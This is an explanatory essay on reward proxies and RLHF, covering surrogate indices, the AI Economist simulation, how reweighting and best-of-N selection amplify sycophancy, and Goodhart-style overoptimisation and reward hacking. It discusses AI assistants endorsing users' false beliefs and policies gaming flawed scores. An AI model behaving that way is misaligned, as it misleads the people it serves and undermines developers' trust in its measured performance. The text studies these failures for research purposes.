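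The weights can be wrong even if the whole effect runs through the short-term outcomes. People with plenty of free time may use a service heavily this week and still be using it next year, so past data can exaggerate how much extra use this week increases later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden common causes can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

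Optimising an index can still work better than optimising a cruder short-term measure. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index for 18-month revenue to learn which customers a company should target. The rule learned from the index detectably improved on the company's existing practice, while rules learned directly from revenue in the first one to six months did not.

### Rewarding a whole economy in a simulation

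Researchers can rerun a simulated economy thousands of times to see which tax rates work best, which governments cannot do with a real one. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used such a simulation to train an artificial tax planner whose reward was a measure of the whole economy's welfare.

The economy had four or ten simulated workers, who collected wood and stone on a small grid, traded these materials and built houses for money. Some earned more per house than others, and reinforcement learning trained them all to gain money while avoiding labour. Each run lasted ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year the planner set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the workers.

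In one set of experiments, welfare was equality multiplied by productivity, which was the sum of all the workers' money. Equality came from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and ran from 0, when one worker had everything, to 1, when all had the same. An economy with 1,000 coins and an equality of 0.5 would score 500, and one with 800 coins and an equality of 0.7 would score 560. In the other experiments, welfare was a weighted sum of the workers' own rewards, with more weight on poorer workers.

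The planner's reward at each step was the change in welfare since the step before:

reward at step *t* = welfare at step *t* − welfare at step *t* − 1

Apart from a small discount for later steps, these rewards add up to the total change in welfare over the run. The planner still had to learn which tax rates caused which changes, which it could do only by trying many rates over about a billion training steps. The workers also had to keep adapting, so the researchers first trained them without taxes and then exposed them to highly random rates.

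With four workers, the planner's taxes scored 12% higher on equality times productivity, and 8% higher on the weighted sum, than taxes from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%, respectively. The planner achieved these gains even though high earners learned to shift income between years to lower their tax bills.

These gains hold only for the welfare measure and the simulation that the researchers chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes both points and notes that the workers could respond to taxes only in ways the simulation allowed. Even the ranking of the existing tax systems changed with the measure. The Saez taxes always scored higher than a version of the US federal income tax on the weighted sum, but often scored lower on equality times productivity.

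The simulated world also had no schools, illness or public services, and only money and labour affected a worker's welfare. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up project, calls itself a proof of concept and likewise does not endorse its learned policies for actual policymaking.

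### How indicators differ from raters

Indicators take longer to collect than raters' judgements. A customer may renew a year after the conversation, when the company has already replaced the model. More judgements can average out raters' careless mistakes, but a recession affects all customers at once, so its effect on an indicator does not average out with more customers. Companies therefore need randomised comparisons.

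Indicators usually cover far more people than a team of raters does. For example, thousands of Facebook users might see a single ad. But indicators do not count everyone equally. A reward based on sales gives more weight to people who buy more. Short experiments include too many heavy users, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, and can miss people who don't use the service during the test. In the hospital data, patients who struggled to get care added little to the costs that the system learned to predict.

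When an indicator is used, often nobody looks at the individual case, and adding human review afterwards may not make up for this. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors were given information about patients with scores above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

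## How does selection on a score change behaviour?

Training on a score changes a system's behaviour by making some of the replies that the starting policy could already give, the high-scoring ones, more likely. This works the same way whether the score comes from raters, a rubric or sales figures.

If RLHF, with its penalty for moving away from the starting policy, could set every probability freely, it would arrive at

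new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

In this formula, β is the optimisation pressure. It equals one divided by the penalty size, which the earlier RLHF formula also called β, so a weaker penalty means a larger β here. Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting policy's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The exponential comes from the penalty, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so any extra reward must be exactly offset by extra penalty. The logarithm must therefore increase linearly with the reward, which means the ratio itself increases exponentially.

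Suppose a customer tells the support assistant that a missing refund is held up at the bank, when the payment actually failed. The assistant endorses this belief in 30% of its replies and corrects it in 70%. The grader scores endorsing replies 1 and correcting replies 0.

| Reply | Starting rate | Weight at β = 1 | New rate | Weight at β = 2 | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the belief | 30% | 2.72 | 54% | 7.39 | 76% |
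| Corrects the belief | 70% | 1 | 46% | 1 | 24% |

The assistant gives the same two replies as before, in different proportions.

### Which traits become more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when this reweighting makes a trait more common. Let *g* be 1 for a reply that has the trait and 0 for one that lacks it, so that the average of *g* is the trait's rate. Let *w* be the weight e^(β × reward), and let E₀ be an average over the starting policy's replies. Under the new policy, the trait's rate is

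E₀[*g* × *w*] / E₀[*w*]

Subtracting the old rate, E₀[*g*], gives

change in rate = (E₀[*g* × *w*] − E₀[*g*] × E₀[*w*]) / E₀[*w*]

The numerator is the covariance between *g* and *w*, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. The denominator, the average weight, is always positive. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential weight among the starting policy's replies. For the support assistant at β = 1, the covariance is 0.361 and the average weight is 1.516, which gives a rise of 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%.

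For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the change also equals

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / Z

where *p* is the starting rate, *m*₁ is the average weight of replies with the trait and *m*₀ is the average weight of those without it. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the policy is undecided. An assistant that endorsed the mistaken belief only 1% of the time would move to just 2.7% at β = 1.

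When the pressure is low, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change is roughly β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it). At β = 0.1 this gives a rise of 2.1 points for the assistant, which matches the exact figure. So when the pressure is low, developers need only check whether replies with the trait score higher on average than replies without it.

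Under heavy selection pressure, the behaviour with the higher average score can become less common, because the exponential weighting lets a few very high scores outweigh the rest. Suppose endorsing replies still score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the best 5% score 3. Endorsing replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.15. At β = 1 the assistant endorses the belief more often than before, 37% of the time. At β = 2 the best corrections outweigh the endorsing replies, and the rate falls to 13%. Likewise, a few flattering replies with exceptionally high scores can make endorsement more common even when corrections have the higher average.

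### Why nobody has to reward the trait on purpose

The training objective does not include the trait *g*. A grader can still make *g* more common without detecting it, as long as *g* tends to accompany something the grader does detect.

Suppose the grader scores only tone, giving a warm reply 1 and a blunt one 0. If 80% of the assistant's endorsing replies are warm but only 50% of its corrections are, the rate of endorsement rises from 30% to 38% at β = 2. It cannot exceed 41%, the share of endorsements among the warm replies, because all warm replies get the same score.

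From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which unintentionally favoured these words too. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without either word.

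The Price equation from evolutionary biology has the same form. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. The first is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, and the second comes from changes in the trait itself. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law* (Frank, 2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms. In training, replies take the place of organisms, and a reply's weight divided by Z takes the place of relative fitness. The second part is zero under the reweighting formula, which changes how common each reply is but not what it contains.

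Frank stresses that the Price equation is only a way of writing down change, true by definition. The covariance theorem similarly must hold if the reweighting formula does, so experiments need to test which traits real reward models favour and how closely real training follows the formula.

### Picking the best of several drafts

Developers can also apply selection without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy drafts N replies, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With four drafts, the support assistant endorses the mistaken belief unless all four correct it. The probability that it endorses the belief is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, the same as from training at β = 2.

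Shapira and colleagues proved a matching theorem for this method. Let *U* be the share of the starting policy's replies that score no higher than a given reply. If there are no ties,

change in rate = N × covariance of *g* and *U*^(N − 1)

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, while exponential reweighting also depends on the distances between them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with a system that has five possible outputs. The top output scores 1.00 and starts with a probability of 0.5%, and the runner-up scores 0.92 and starts with 3.5%. Reweighting at a pressure of 20 raises the top output to 33% and the runner-up to 47%. The runner-up stays ahead because it scores almost as well and started out seven times as likely. Picking the best of 4,096 drafts returns the top output almost every time.

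The two methods can still behave alike in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied both to language-model responses, using 8,192 samples per prompt for the exponential version. The benefit of training the reward model on more comparisons followed the same kind of curve with both methods.

Best-of-N also moves the policy a limited distance. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for four drafts and 5.9 for a thousand. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the actual divergence can be lower. For the support assistant with four drafts, it is about 0.45.

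### How a small bias among raters becomes a reward gap

When a reward learned from human feedback favours a trait, it is usually because the comparisons behind it did. In the earlier example of raters under strain, a bias moved their choices from 50% to 53% in favour of comforting replies and created a reward gap of about 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate that optimisation multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(β × gap). If the starting policy gives two replies equally often, the favoured one reaches 53% at β = 1, the same shift as in the raters' choices, and 77% at β = 10, a shift nine times as large.

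Shapira and colleagues extend the calculation from one pair of replies to whole groups. For every pair of an endorsing and a correcting reply, they convert the probability *P* that raters prefer the endorsing one into log-odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), and then average the results. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly and data is unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the two groups.

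Endorsing replies can win most comparisons with corrections and still get a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of endorsing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so plainly wrong that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsing replies then win 54% of comparisons, but the few lopsided losses pull their average log-odds down to −0.09, so the reward model scores them slightly lower on average than corrections.

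Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. When they don't, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee a reward gap only if the raters' bias is large compared with the reward model's error. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the average log-odds must exceed 0.22, which is roughly a 56% preference. A bias of 3 points is too small for the guarantee, although it may still produce a gap.

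Reward models can also pick up preferences that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features of replies that might mislead reward models. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The researchers trace this to quirks in the training data, which the reward models magnified. A developer who found no bias among the raters could therefore still have a biased reward.

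Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found that raters tend to prefer responses that match the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters may share the user's misconception. If so, this preference should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as happens when developers train on users' own reactions. They did not test this conjecture.

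### Does the tilt predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour endorsing a mistake. They took factual questions from collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

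For each prompt, the researchers used different instructions to have a language model generate 64 replies that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models, which were trained on human comparisons and had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. On most prompts, truthful replies had the higher average score, so selection should have made the model more accurate.

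The researchers then tested this prediction on a different model, which had 8 billion parameters and had not yet gone through RLHF. They divided the prompts by whether endorsing the user's mistake or correcting it had scored higher, and applied best-of-N selection to the model's replies. As N grew, the model endorsed the mistake more often on prompts where endorsement had scored higher, and less often on prompts where correction had.

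The tilt thus predicted the direction of change in both groups. This was largely expected, since the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the replies, and the theorem makes any other result unlikely. But the researchers had measured the tilt on replies that other models were instructed to write, and it still held for replies that this model produced by itself. That matters to a developer who wants to check a reward model before using it.

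The 8-billion-parameter model also endorsed more mistakes with RLHF than without it. This comparison covers only one pair of models and does not show that the measured tilts caused the difference.

The instructions may also have affected the estimate of 30% to 40%. Replies written to support the user may sound more encouraging or confident than replies written to correct them, and reward models may score that style higher regardless of content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or emotional tone. This is a problem for predicting drift only if ordinary endorsements and corrections differ less in style than those written to instruction.

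### Traits that the starting policy never shows

If a reply has a starting probability of zero, multiplying that probability by any weight leaves it at zero. Best-of-N has the same limit because it can only return a reply that the policy drafted.

Strictly speaking, this almost never applies to language models because, as Wahi points out, they normally give every permitted sequence of words some probability, however tiny. In practice, the limit depends on sampling. The reweighting formula covers every possible reply, but training can only reward replies that the policy produces. If a reply turns up once in a million samples on average, a training run that draws 80,000 samples has only about an 8% chance of producing it.

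Researchers have looked for this limit in models trained on problems with checkable answers, often by comparing how many problems a model solves on its first try with how many it solves at least once in, say, 256 tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier results in which standard training raised the first number but often failed to raise the second, and sometimes lowered it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that training without outside exploration mostly changes how likely the model is to do things it can already do.

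The limit is not absolute, though. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model had failed to solve in 256 tries before training became solvable during training. As training went on, the model also lost the ability to solve more and more problems that it could previously solve. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a solution was impossible, because a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each try would fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Practice on easier problems may also raise the chance of solving harder ones.

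Repeated rounds of training make rare behaviour easier to reach, because each round starts from the policy the last one produced. Suppose the support assistant endorses the mistaken belief once in 1,000 replies, endorsing still scores 1, and each round applies a pressure of 2. The rate rises to 0.7% after one round, 5% after two, 29% after three and 75% after four. The share of graded replies that endorse the belief therefore grows from 1 in 1,000 in the first round to about 1 in 20 in the third.

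Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, show that if each round of training reaches its optimum, *k* rounds are equivalent to one round at *k* times the optimisation pressure. A developer who applies a cautious penalty in every round can therefore still produce a heavily optimised policy.

One round of training can also affect the next through the data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the texts it had used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation. It describes a loop in which a reward makes a verbal habit more common, the model's outputs become training examples, and the next round of training makes the habit more common still. GPT-5.5 used the words more than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

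### How far real training follows the formula

The formula describes an optimum that real training only approximates. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. A developer who calculated the covariance only for the training prompts would have missed this.

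The training method also affects what a policy learns. Ackermann and colleagues compared training with a fixed penalty of 0.06 to training with a penalty of 0.3 and repeated resets of the starting policy. The formula predicts that the two should match after five resets, and their rewards were similar at that point. But a separate reward model, which stood in for the true goal, scored the policy trained with resets significantly higher, so the two policies had learned different behaviour, which the formula alone cannot explain.

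Some developers now drop the penalty when simple rules can check the answers. The formula would then imply unlimited pressure and a policy that gives only top-scoring replies. Real runs stop before that, so the outcome depends on how long training lasts and which replies the policy happens to sample.

The theorem also assumes that the reward stays fixed, but companies such as Meta retrain their reward models as the policy changes. This is easier to accommodate because, at any moment, a small increase in pressure changes a trait's rate in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the reward under the current policy. Developers who replace the reward model can recalculate the covariance with the new model and the current policy, but a tilt measured at the start may no longer predict changes well.

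The remaining assumption, that the trait is bounded, holds in practice. A yes-or-no trait can only be 0 or 1, and any real system limits the length of a reply.

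## When does a higher score mean a worse result?

Selecting for a score makes high-scoring behaviour more common, which helps as long as that behaviour also serves the intended goal. Overoptimisation begins when developers optimise the score so far that results, judged by that goal, stop improving or get worse. Whether and when this happens depends largely on why the score and the goal differ.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

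| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example from the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors | The top-rated reply owes part of its mark to a generous rater |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones | Longer replies solve more problems up to 200 words, but training pushes them to 2,000 |
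| Causal | Someone acts to raise the score, and the action breaks its link with the goal | The company closes every ticket automatically after a day |
| Adversarial | People or systems with other aims exploit the measurement | A contractor who earns a fee per closed ticket splits one request into three |

### Ordinary measurement error

The regressional mechanism is the mildest, and it affects every inexact measurement. Suppose a reply's score is its true value plus a random error, where the two are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 drafts scores about 3.5 on average.

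Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the value of such a reply. When both averages are zero, it becomes

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Here the fraction is one half, so the winning draft is worth about 1.8. A developer who took the score at face value would overestimate the draft, but it is still better than a randomly chosen one, which is worth 0 on average. With 10,000 drafts, the winner scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. The extra selection has widened the gap between score and value, but it has still produced a better draft.

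Larger errors make selection less useful but not harmful. If the error has four times the variance of the value, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts scores 5.6 and has a value of 1.1. Under these assumptions, value always rises with the score, so a fall in value must have another cause.

### Errors with heavy tails

Selection works very differently if some errors are enormous. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a well-known example.

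Suppose again that value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, but the error now exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1. The table shows the average value of the replies that remain if a developer keeps only those above a certain score.

| Keep replies scoring above | Average value, bell-curve error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
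| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a score above 100 almost certainly comes from a huge error. Such errors occur about once in a million replies, but a true value anywhere near 100 is far rarer. The highest-scoring replies are therefore of ordinary quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in cases like this the average value returns to its starting level as the cut-off rises. They also proved that harder selection can raise value without limit if value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of value.

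Even with a KL penalty, a policy's average reward can rise sharply while the true value of its replies hardly changes. Suppose the reward exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ under the starting policy, and a new policy gives replies with rewards above a million once in every 1,000 replies. This raises the average reward by at least about 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.03 because the policy behaves as before 99.9% of the time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a bound under which the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.26 if rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Using rarer and more extreme rewards, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, its average barely changes.

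Kwa and colleagues showed that such policies exist, but did not show that training finds them. They think training would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence, which could also raise value. Light-tailed or bounded rewards prevent the problem.

They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for a chat model's replies roughly followed a bell curve. They then searched for token sequences that would get extreme rewards from the larger reward model. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore a more plausible danger for other rewards, such as a trading system's profits, than for reward models like these.

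Even when errors have light tails, selecting for high scores can fail to find high-value replies if the size of the error depends on the value. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, raters judge very good and very bad replies perfectly but make large errors on middling ones, equally in both directions. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, a score of 6 nearly always belongs to a middling reply with a large positive error. The average value of replies scoring above the cut-off then stays below 1, however high the cut-off is.

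### Measuring the turning point

Developers had often seen results get worse under heavy optimisation, but they had rarely measured the decline carefully because human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

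The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N selection: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

The fitted numbers *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. A larger *a* means a steeper initial gain, and a larger *b* means an earlier and lower peak. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, best-of-N selection would reach a peak gold score of 1 at *d* = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 drafts. At *d* = 4 the gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

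Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, so developers could optimise against them further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. Their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

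The gold score peaked and then fell at a much higher KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N selection, so a KL limit that works for one method is a poor guide for the other. In this experiment, adding a KL penalty also did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop diverging sooner, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

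Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. As the policy changes, it produces replies unlike those the proxy learned from, and the proxy scores them wrongly. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails, offer a compatible explanation. They suggest that Gao and colleagues still found a decline because the proxy's errors are not independent of value. Replies that score well because of an error may also have features that make them worse.

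The experiment used a gold model as a stand-in for people, so it could not measure the harm from wrong ratings, such as high marks for a polite but false promise of a refund. The models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods such as DPO, which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, so they overoptimise too.

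Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

The researchers tested the effect of *M* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for ln *M* and 57% for a straight line in *M*. For the larger proxies, ln *M* fitted significantly worse than its square root. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

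More data therefore helps only slightly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln *M*) by only 40%. The experiments used best-of-N selection and exponential reweighting of sampled replies, so the rule still needs testing with human raters and full reinforcement learning.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also lead to harm without any random error if it omits things that compete with the measured ones for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and more of each is better, but limited resources prevent them from having unlimited amounts of everything. The proxy is fixed, depends on only some of the attributes, and increases with each one it includes. The optimiser continues until the proxy is as high as possible.

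If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of these attributes were above that level, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so it could not already have been at its maximum.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four numbers, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

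Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and none can fall below zero. The total is 18.8. As the optimiser shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two have fallen to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the stronger result that optimising any such proxy can eventually make people worse off by any amount. This requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall low enough. The first condition holds, for instance, if increasing an attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses as the attribute grows, and some technical conditions are met.

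Neth objects to both requirements. If the omitted attributes cannot fall very far, full optimisation may still leave people better off than before, as it does for someone who starts with little happiness and little beauty. The condition about impossible or very bad states also excludes every measure of value that has a minimum, which seems too strict because a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

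Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if the best possible state always includes more than the minimum of some omitted attribute. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state, though it may still improve on the starting state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

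The content example meets the Actual Balance condition because, with well-being at zero, the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.3, which is less than the initial total of 18.8. If all four attributes had started at 1, the condition would fail, and optimising the proxy would raise the total from 4 to 14.1.

Actual Balance is a more useful test than the original condition because it compares the outcome with today's situation and only requires people to rank states from better to worse. But it still describes the end of the process, and real optimisation may stop long before then. It also does not predict how soon things get worse.

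A proxy can also fail because it rewards something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that equals the true reward except for a small extra reward at an intermediate step. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a reward of *M* but commits the system to a very long wait in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives *M*/20 for being at the intermediate step, so the best policy under the proxy is to stay there and collect the small reward indefinitely. Similarly, an assistant that earned a small bonus for each clarifying question might keep asking questions instead of fixing the payment.

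### Why value can rise before it falls

Even a proxy that includes everything that matters can make value rise and then fall if it gives the attributes the wrong weights. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with less weight on later steps. With finitely many situations and actions, the possible policies form a region with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and training moves the policy in the direction that raises the reward fastest.

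If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, a step along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But the policy eventually reaches a face of the region and can then move only along that face, where the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

Suppose the support company can divide 5 units of effort between politeness and accuracy. The proxy is 3 × politeness + accuracy, but the true value is politeness + 3 × accuracy. The angle between their weight vectors, (3, 1) and (1, 3), is about 53 degrees.

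| | Politeness | Accuracy | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All effort in use | 3 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Highest proxy | 5 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

At first some effort is unused, so politeness and accuracy can both increase. Once all the effort is in use, more politeness means less accuracy. The proxy keeps rising while the true value falls from 9 to 5.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this pattern is in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. This figure depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate for commercial systems. It does suggest that such a fall is neither rare nor inevitable when a proxy is imperfect.

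### Can a proxy be completely safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such switch is possible, they call the pair unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic over cleaning both other rooms. A proxy can also safely ignore some differences in value. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, counting them equally causes no problem. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it favours cleaning the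 attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

Real policies often involve randomness, which makes it much harder to ensure that a higher proxy score never means a worse result. Suppose three replies have true values of 0, 2 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2. The proxy ranks them correctly. But a policy that always gives the middle reply has a true value of 2 and a proxy score of 1, while one that gives the worst reply 40% of the time and the best 60% has a true value of 1.8 and a proxy score of 1.2. Training on the proxy would favour the second policy, even though its true value is lower.

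Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If policies can assign any probabilities to actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Otherwise, because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, some small change in these frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other.

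Other unhackable proxies do exist when there are finitely many policies to choose from, as when a company picks one of 20 finished versions of its assistant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the points representing the policies must not all lie on one line. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and the company's own score may not be one.

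The definition is very strict because one pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and training would never reach either policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes it as clearly too restrictive a test of whether a proxy is reasonable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest looking for proxies that are approximately safe, safe with high probability, or safe under limited optimisation.

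### When a proxy is safe enough to optimise

Developers can optimise a score hardest when its errors are light-tailed and unrelated to value. Random disagreement among raters may produce errors close to this kind, but reward models trained on the raters' judgements apparently do not, since Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall as optimisation continued.

If the errors do depend on value, the developer has to limit the optimisation pressure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recommends letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the limit then requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The developer loses possible gains if the limit is tighter than this and risks exploiting the proxy's errors if it is looser.

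When a proxy leaves out some attributes, small changes are still safe if it includes the ones that currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a small increase divided by the resources it uses. In the content example, a small increase in revenue or engagement uses less than half as many resources as the same increase in diversity or well-being, because revenue and engagement start out lower. Shifting resources towards them therefore helps until all four are equal, where the total peaks. The guarantee assumes that the optimiser does not waste resources. As Neth points out, designers also need to know how much the omitted attributes matter, and they usually choose a proxy because those attributes are hard to measure.

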